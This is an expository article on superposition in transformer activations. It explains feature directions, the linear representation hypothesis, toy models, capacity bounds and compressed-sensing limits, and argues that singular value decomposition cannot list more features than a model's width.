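# Superposition in transformer representations, and why singular value decomposition misses most features

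## Activations, features and directions

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers, and much of the work on it concerns transformers, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool for finding structure in a table of numbers, describes data with directions at right angles to one another, and a space has no more of these than it has dimensions. If a transformer represents more properties than that, SVD cannot list them all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason why the field turned from such methods to sparse dictionary learning, which can return more directions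 than dimensions.

The argument relies on the assumption that properties of the input correspond to directions. How a transformer stores information determines what this assumption means and how far it is true.

### The activation vector and the residual stream

A transformer processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a list of numbers and revises that list at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is the activation vector, h, and the number of entries in it is the width, d. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has a width of 768 (*One dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, LessWrong). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of dimensions for small models to tens of thousands for large ones.

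Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update from the current vector and adds it on, so that after any layer

h = (the token's initial vector) + (everything the blocks so far have added).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes by adding its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, reasoning that for a fixed input the neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it.

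The feed-forward block multiplies the activation vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to width d. The numbers in the middle are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written into the stream, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that demand for space in it must be very high. The neuron count supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because many neurons may write much the same thing, leaving fewer distinct things to store.

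The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status. The neuron coordinates do, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Examining coordinates one at a time is thus pointless in the residual stream and unreliable among the neurons, so researchers look at directions instead.

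### Directions in two dimensions

A direction is also a list of d numbers, which gives the proportions in which to move along each coordinate. We compare two vectors using their dot product, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For two vectors of length one, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Vectors with a dot product of zero are called orthogonal. The dimension of a space is the largest number of directions that can all be orthogonal to one another, which is 2 for a plane and 768 for the activations of GPT-2 Small.

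Take a model of width two, and suppose that it represents how much a text concerns cats along the direction (1, 0) and how happy the text is along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one. For a text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 1, the activation vector is

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The dot product of h with the cat direction is 2.6, which overstates the cat value by 0.6. The excess comes from happiness, because the two directions have a dot product of 0.6. If happiness lay along (0, 1), orthogonal to cats, h would be (2, 1) and the dot product would be exactly 2. We can still recover the exact value when the directions overlap by reading it with a different vector from the one that stores it. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happiness direction, so its dot product with h is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. This example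 adds numbers to a drawing in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026).

### What counts as a feature

Cats and happiness are features in this example, but researchers do not agree on what a feature is in general. *Toy Models*, by Elhage and colleagues, considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. The second includes only properties that people understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and no chemist had noticed. The paper loosely adopts the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This definition also makes the features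 of one model depend on what some larger model would do, so nobody can check it by examining only the model being studied.

Other authors place features inside the network. Barez and colleagues treat a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on the associated behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the things called features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

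Some of the disagreement is only verbal, because "feature" has been used both for what a model represents and for the direction that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle, a distinction borrowed from the philosophy of mind. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a content, and the direction along which a model represents it is a vehicle. From here on, a feature is a property of the input whose value the model represents. Its feature direction is the vector that the model adds to the activation, in proportion to that value, when the feature is active. Garg and colleagues also treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, but on their definition features exist even if no model does. The definition used here also requires the model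 to represent the value, so the number of features, n, depends on the model.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct list of features. Biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the true decomposition of an animal, and a network might likewise support several descriptions, each useful for a different purpose. This doubt also applies to the claim that SVD misses most features, which assumes there is a correct list to compare it against. But even without one correct list, SVD leaves out some features under any description that has more features than dimensions.

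### The linear representation hypothesis

Write the values of all n features for one input as a list f, and place their feature directions side by side as the columns w₁ to wₙ of a matrix W, with d rows and n columns. The linear representation hypothesis is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

usually with "approximately equal" in place of the equals sign. The linearity lies only in the step from features to activations. Whether a text is ironic is a complicated, nonlinear function of its words, and the hypothesis allows for that. Its claim is that once the model has computed a value for irony, it stores the value by adding a multiple of one fixed vector.

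The equation means little without a definition of f. Any activation vector satisfies it if W is the identity matrix and the "features" are the entries of h. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The hypothesis is substantive when f consists of properties that someone can specify without looking at h.

Features are also usually assumed to be sparse, meaning that each one is zero on most inputs. A passage is about only a few of the many possible topics, so only a small number of features, k, should be active at any token. If a model had 100,000 features and each was active on one token in a thousand, an average of 100 would be active at a time. This assumption applies only to f, and h may contain no zeros.

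*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which linear directions represent all the features that a network uses, from a weak form, in which they represent some. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey reports several. The candidates include the features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that fill a small subspace rather than one direction, although *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that one-dimensional features can produce similar shapes once compressed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. An earlier essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued that finding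 many features that are directions is poor evidence that all of them are. Its author later wrote that the title should have been firmer.

The weak form, that some features have directions, has good support. Researchers have found single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or the refusal of a request, and adding or removing those vectors changes what the model writes. Under the weak form the equation needs a remainder, h = Wf + ξ, where ξ is whatever the directions do not account for. The case against SVD does not require the strong form, but it does require more than d features to have directions, which does not follow from the weak form.

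The dispute comes partly from imprecise wording. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models* had combined two separate claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly, meaning that features present together are represented by the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature has a longer vector. Olah thought linearity was much more important, because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions but not to features whose vectors don't add.

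### Storing a value and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented when h = Wf. They are linearly accessible when each feature i has a reading vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within a small error ε of fᵢ on every input under consideration. The usual reason for expecting networks to represent features linearly is that it makes the features easy to use. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product with h, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Garg and colleagues object that this argument conflates the two properties.

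In the model of width two, both properties hold when cats and happiness are the only features, even though their directions overlap. Now let the model represent a third feature along some third direction in the plane. To read cats exactly, whatever the values of the other two features, a vector would have to be orthogonal to both of their directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The equation h = Wf still holds, but accurate linear reading is now possible only for a restricted set of inputs or with some tolerance for error, though a nonlinear readout may do better. Linear reading depends on each bᵢ being nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but those directions need not be orthogonal to one another.

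A less strict standard also exists for features that are either present or absent. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls such a feature weakly linearly represented if some vector separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. A threshold on the dot product with that vector then identifies which inputs have the feature, although the dot product may vary widely within either group. This can make computation harder for later layers, because two features can each meet the standard while the feature "both are present" does not.

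### Testing, listing and showing use

To test whether a model represents that a text is in French, a researcher can collect texts in French and in other languages, record the model's activation vectors, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Training the probe requires labels, so this method can find only features that someone already thought to look for. If a linear probe fails, the feature may still be present, because a nonlinear readout might succeed. Even a successful probe shows only a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

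Finding unknown features is a different problem from probing for known ones. The researcher has a large collection of unlabeled activation vectors and wants to recover the columns of W, which are the feature directions. Researchers use both SVD and sparse dictionary learning to attempt this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at probing does not guarantee success here, because a readout may recover the value of every feature even when the activations alone do not determine the directions.

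To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In one common experiment, they run a model on "the capital of France is", replace some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the replaced activations carry information that the answer depends on. The experiment cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A successful intervention also does not show that researchers have found the whole representation. For example, a single direction can turn a model's refusals on and off, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also represent refusal.

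Shi and colleagues use a finer division, with six levels of claim. Four are detecting a feature, reading it accurately, identifying its direction and changing behaviour through it. The other two concern a whole account of the model. One is that a reconstruction can replace h without changing the model's behaviour, and the other is that the account predicts the results of interventions nobody used in building it. They do not assume that a claim at one level implies those below it.

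The argument against SVD is about using it to list the features a model represents. If a researcher builds a dataset around one contrast, such as true and false statements, and finds that contrast in the leading SVD direction, they have tested for a specific feature. SVD uses no labels, but the researcher had already chosen the feature when they built the dataset.

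## What superposition is

Superposition works because a readout that fails for some combinations of feature values can still succeed on the inputs a model receives in practice, where few features are active at a time.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* defines superposition by two conditions, and Shi and colleagues use the same definition in their survey. A set of features is in superposition if both of these hold:

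- Overlap: each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recovery: a single readout gives the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

The score for recovery is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature).

R² equals 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the feature's average value. The recovery condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature, where ε is the tolerance. Because R² averages over inputs, a readout can meet the condition and still fail badly on rare ones.

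The cat and happiness features from the earlier example meet both conditions because their directions overlap and a linear readout recovers both values exactly. They are two features in two dimensions, so superposition in this sense does not require more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues instead test whether WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of feature directions, lacks an inverse. The cat and happiness directions fail this test because their matrix has an inverse. Taken literally, though, a model can pass the test by giving d features orthogonal directions and leaving out all the others, even though those directions don't overlap. The argument against SVD requires that some readout can recover more than d features, and neither definition guarantees this. Shi and colleagues therefore count the largest set of features that meets both conditions and divide by d.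 The argument against SVD concerns models where this ratio is above 1.

A feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout (which may also add a constant) reaches the tolerance. It is in nonlinear superposition if some readout reaches the tolerance but no linear one does. The distinction matters once n exceeds d, because Shi and colleagues' bound for linear readouts implies that the best linear R² scores of n uncorrelated features add up to at most d. With 1,000 uncorrelated features in 100 dimensions, the average score is at most 0.1. So a model that stores many more features than dimensions needs either a nonlinear readout or features whose values are correlated.

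### Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain why so many neurons do. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Even if a layer has only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions are orthogonal, rotating those directions away from the neuron axes can make each neuron respond to several features.

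Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds only to cats and one that responds only to happiness. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, so that cats lie along (0.71, 0.71) and happiness along (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 1 then gives the neurons the values (0.71, 2.12), and neither number alone is enough to work out the value of either feature. But the two directions are still orthogonal, so taking dot products with them recovers exactly 2 and 1. The neurons are polysemantic even though the features don't interfere and are not in superposition.

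Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random initial weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. Using theory and experiments, they traced this to several causes, including regularisation (a penalty added during training) and noise in the neurons. They called the result incidental polysemanticity and offered it as an addition to the usual explanation, a shortage of neurons.

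It is unclear how common this mechanism is in large models. Sharing a neuron does little harm if its two features never occur together, but inputs that contain both should push training to separate them. Even if the mechanism is rare, its existence means we cannot conclude from a list of polysemantic neurons that n is greater than d. To establish that, we have to look at the feature directions and count how many values a readout recovers.

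### Two features on one axis

The smallest case with more features than dimensions has two features and a width of one. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and store them with opposite signs:

h = f₁ − f₂.

The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). There are four possible inputs.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimates of f₁ and f₂ | Probability |
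|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | p² |

The readout is wrong only when both features are active. They then cancel, and it reports both as absent. The mean squared error for each feature is p², and its variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.99 when each feature is active on 1% of inputs and 0.89 at 10%. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

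The best linear readout of f₁ has an R² of 1/2 at every value of p. Half of the variance of h comes from f₂, and a linear readout cannot remove it. If the estimate of f₁ rises when h goes from 0 to 1, it must fall by the same amount when h goes from 0 to −1, even though f₁ is usually zero at both h = 0 and h = −1. Making the features rarer reduces the error and the variance of f₁ in the same proportion, so R² does not improve.

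A researcher who fitted a linear regression here would conclude that the axis holds about half of each feature. A nonlinear probe that applied a threshold to h would do much better, because h > 1/2 identifies f₁ correctly unless both features are active.

Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, compare sharing the axis with giving all of it to f₁ and always reporting f₂ as zero. Leaving f₂ out gives a total squared error of p, against 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. A fairer alternative reports the average of f₂ instead of zero, which lowers the error to p(1 − p) and the threshold to 1/3. In either case, leaving a feature out causes error whenever it is active, while sharing causes error only when both are active, which is far less likely for rare features.

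### Three features in a plane

Now suppose three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. The feature values are zero or positive, and we estimate each one by taking the dot product of h with its direction and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so all three estimates are exact for any t.

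If all three features are active with the same value, their vectors add up to zero. The activation vector is then the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two inputs.

When two features are active, the ReLU readout gets their values wrong. With values 1, 1 and 0, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout finds the right two features but halves their values. With values 1, 0.2 and 0, it misses the weaker feature completely. Subtracting the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplying by 2/3 recovers all three values exactly whenever at most two features are active. The ReLU readout fails on these inputs because it is too simple, but no readout can recover the values when all three features are equally active.

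Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same arrangement with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue, and each colour is a mixture of them. Dark red (red at 1/3, green and blue at zero) gets the same vector as salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3), because adding an equal amount of all three primaries doesn't change the vector. If colours are limited to mixtures of at most two primaries, each vector stands for only one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

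### A network that learns to share dimensions

These arrangements were chosen by hand. To see whether training would produce them, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that compresses n feature values into d numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wf, and the estimate of f is ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The same matrix W both stores and reads the features, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error

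‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²,

with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they generated artificial ones. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest.

*Toy Models of Superposition* first tested a model with five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active on every input, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. This resembles principal component analysis, which keeps the orthogonal directions that account for most of the variance. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions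 followed the same pattern, with the less important features sharing directions first.

They also trained a version without the ReLU. It always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. A comparison of the two losses explains why. For the linear version, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as more features get vectors of length one, and the second rises as those vectors overlap. For the linear model, storing more than d features never reduces the total.

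With the ReLU, consider the inputs on which exactly one feature is active, with value 1. Their contribution to the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

An overlap with a negative dot product now adds nothing to the loss, which is why opposite pairs appear so early. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so the model needs a negative bias to cancel the interference. That bias also shrinks the estimates of active features, and the model compensates with longer vectors.

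Sparsity matters because it makes inputs with one active feature much more common than inputs with several. In the linear model, one active feature is enough to cause interference, so sparsity reduces the error from sharing dimensions and the error from leaving a feature out by the same factor. The ReLU can remove the interference from a single active feature, so the remaining error comes mainly from features being active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues later proved that a readout of this form, with a suitable bias, identifies exactly which features are active if the features are binary, their directions are well spread, and few enough are active.

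To isolate the effect of importance, Elhage and colleagues used two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. The model represented only the first feature, only the second, or both on the same axis, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The binary example above shows roughly where the boundaries lie. If the second feature has importance I, the loss is Ip(1 − p) when it is left out and (1 + I)p² when the two features share the axis. Sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + 2I), which is 1/3 for equally important features and 1/12 when I is 0.1.

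These boundaries depend on which arrangements one compares. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without biases and found another arrangement. When both features were important and often active, their weights could be equal, so that the model stored their sum and could not tell them apart. Shi and colleagues add that the experimental diagrams show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

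### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues next made all features equally important and equally sparse, with 400 features and a width of 30. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a value of 1, and a feature with an exact opposite has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. One might expect these values to vary smoothly with sparsity. Instead they clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement.

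| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The model filled its 30 dimensions with many of these small shapes, each in its own orthogonal subspace. Features interfere only with others in the same shape, which limits how many can interfere at once. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy. This is because minimising the ReLU loss is a similar packing problem when all features have the same length and importance, the biases are zero, and each input has one active feature.

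Unequal features distort the shapes. In a pentagon of five features, making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it. When that feature was instead about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it, and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs made up of the other four.

Such neat shapes probably don't exist in language models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were at least partly specific to the toy model, and later work supports this. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) changed the task and found one large group of overlapping features instead of many small ones.

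### Dividing a limited capacity

Scherlis and colleagues called the same fraction of a dimension a feature's capacity. They proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most d. Superposition then becomes a question of how a model should divide d units of capacity among n features, each of which can receive between 0 and 1.

When capacity is divided optimally, giving slightly more to any feature with a fractional share reduces the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity still reduces the loss by more than this common rate when the feature already has nearly a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first bit reduces the loss by less than that rate. This explains why so many features in the toy models had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. The argument does not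 depend on the particular loss, but the loss does affect whether any features get fractional shares.

One case has been worked out in full. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², using fewer neurons than features, where each neuron squares a linear combination of the features. The weight vᵢ is the feature's importance. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the answer depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of fᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with rare, large values.

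If the features' kurtosis κ is 3 or less, the d most important features get a full dimension each and the others get nothing. Above 3, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on the total capacity. Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), or 180 when p is 0.01. At that kurtosis, the upper importance limit for sharing is about 90 times the lower one, so features of very unequal importance can share dimensions. The value 3 is specific to this task and cannot be assumed to hold for transformers. Capacity measures only geometry, so a feature's share of a dimension does not determine how accurately a readout recovers it.

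The early experiments used at most a few hundred features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active on each input. At small widths, the model represented only some of the features, with vectors of similar length, and gave the rest vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The model represented more features as the width grew, until at a critical width it represented all 10,000. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation.

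The model stored more features than it had dimensions on both sides of the transition. A model can therefore use superposition and still leave out many features of its data. Below the critical width, the loss came mostly from omitted features and fell slowly as the width increased. Above it, the loss came from interference and fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. When some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were generally the last to get a vector, and the model needed a larger width to represent every feature.

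Guo and colleagues also proved that, for sparse independent features, a layout without superposition is never the best one. In any model that stores d features at right angles, adding one more feature directly opposite an existing one brings a benefit proportional to p and interference proportional to p², as in the two-feature example. The benefit therefore outweighs the interference when p is small. The proof does not cover real text, because its features are not independent.

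### When features occur together

Some features tend to occur together, as words about animals do. Elhage and colleagues tested small sets of features that were always active together. The model placed them at right angles when it had room and side by side when it had less. With still less room, it merged two features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that were never active together ended up opposite each other.

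In one experiment, a model with a width of ten stored two sets of ten features. It stored each set along nearly orthogonal directions, and only features from different sets overlapped. If transformers do something similar, the features active in a narrow collection of texts might barely overlap, even though the model as a whole is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this could justify using principal component analysis on such collections.

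*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same toy model, so the true features are known, but takes their correlations from real text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears there and 0 if not.

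The estimate of feature i before the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum is the interference. In the earlier toy models it was noise, which the model had to keep small or filter out. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and their directions have a positive dot product, the presence of "December" raises the estimate of "Christmas" on inputs where it should usually be high. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

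In the extreme case, the n feature values are so strongly correlated that they vary in only d dimensions. A linear readout then recovers all of them exactly, even though n is greater than d and the directions overlap. Principal component analysis finds such a solution. But linear methods return at most d directions, and none of these has to be the direction of a single word.

The trained network used both constructive interference and filtering. The words for the months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98 even though none of their directions were orthogonal. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real text but almost zero when each word was presented alone, so the network was recovering them largely from related words. On 81% of the test inputs that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the estimate.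 When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the estimate low.

Correlated features are more likely to take this form when the width is small or when training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Recovering n features by filtering requires n vectors of length about one, so their squared lengths add up to about n. For a linear solution that projects onto d dimensions, the total is only d. In a synthetic test with twelve features arranged in a cycle, the network learned the linear solution at widths below six, arranged the features in opposite pairs at widths from six to ten, and gave each feature its own dimension at width twelve.

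In a network of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, using an R² of 0.5 as the cutoff. The 522 were the most frequent words. The linear group is smaller than the width, so the total exceeds 800 only because of the words that need a nonlinear readout. Even with this lenient cutoff, the two groups together make up less than half of the vocabulary. Counting words by whether their directions look meaningful would be a mistake, because even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by topic.

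An orderly shape can also appear without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using data in which no cities were correlated. The cities' vectors contained a map because the network had learned a direction for each of the two coordinates. Two coordinates need only two dimensions, so they explain the map without any overlapping features.

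## How many features fit in a given width

The toy models stored more features than they had dimensions. The number of extra features a given width allows depends on what one counts. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities used in discussions of capacity, including the number of directions with little overlap, the number of features a readout can recover, and the number of new features a layer can compute. These quantities can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same width.

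### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions has room for exactly d orthogonal directions. If we allow small overlaps it has room for many more, and we can find them by choosing at random. Set every entry of n directions to +1/√d or −1/√d by flipping a coin. Each direction then has length one, and the dot product of any two is an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d in size. Garg and colleagues apply a standard bound on such averages, Hoeffding's inequality:

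probability that |wᵢ·wⱼ| exceeds μ ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair's overlap exceeds μ is below n² exp(−dμ²/2). If n is at most exp(dμ²/4), that probability is less than 1, so at least one choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit therefore grows exponentially with the width. The same conclusion follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that n points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log n with their distances almost unchanged.

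Exponential growth can start slowly. At width 768 and a maximum overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees only six directions, far fewer than the 768 orthogonal ones. Raising the maximum overlap to 0.2 increases the number to about 2,200. At width 4,096, the formula gives 28,000 directions for a maximum overlap of 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for 0.2.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark of artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. Each feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15. They calculate that at widths of 6,000 and above, this average would stay below 0.1 even with 10¹³ random directions.

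### Overlap that no arrangement can remove

Once n exceeds d, some overlap is unavoidable. For directions of length one, the squared overlaps satisfy

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − d)/d,

where the sum counts each pair twice. To see why, consider the matrix WᵀW of all dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d each. That minimum is n²/d, and subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves n(n − d)/d.

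For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with two others and −0.809 with the other two. The squares add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in total, so the pentagon reaches the bound exactly.

The largest single overlap must be at least as big as the typical one, which gives the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

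For five directions in a plane, the Welch lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.61. The best arrangement, a regular pentagon, has a largest overlap of 0.81, so the bound cannot always be reached.

With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must add up to at least 20.3 on average. Random directions give 21.3, so rearranging them can barely reduce the total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that even the best possible arrangement would hardly reduce the largest overlaps either. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, minimised the largest overlap directly and found otherwise. For 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, Guha's fitted formulas put it at about 0.19 when the directions are random and about 0.06 when they are optimised.

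### Recovering the active features

An activation vector is a sum of several feature directions. Reading out the features therefore requires both keeping the directions apart and identifying which ones are in the sum.

Identifying which 20 of 16,384 features are active takes about 219 bits, while 768 coordinates with 256 distinguishable levels each can hold 6,144 bits. The allowed complexity of the readout therefore limits the number of features more than information capacity does.

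When n exceeds d, the equation h = Wf has infinitely many solutions, but there may be only one with few active features. Sparse optimisation searches for that one. A common version, basis pursuit, picks the solution whose feature values have the smallest sum of absolute values. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that if the feature directions are suitable, a width of order k·log(n/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. Random directions are suitable with high probability. Keeping every pair of directions well apart isn't sufficient, because the three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as a plane allows, yet they add up to zero. For 20 active features out of 16,384, k·ln(n/k) is 134, so the required width is some multiple of that.

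Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a transformer's next layer starts by multiplying h by a fixed matrix. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide h must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary when n is large enough compared with k. The necessary width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, whereas the width needed for basis pursuit grows only linearly.

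The proof that a width of order k² log n is enough uses random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. The dot product of h with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. At most k active features interfere with the reading, each by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε. Overlaps this small need a width of about 4(k/ε)² ln n, by the earlier formula.

With k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the construction needs 62,000 dimensions for 16,384 features, which is more than if each feature had its own dimension. It needs fewer dimensions than features only above about 72,000 features.

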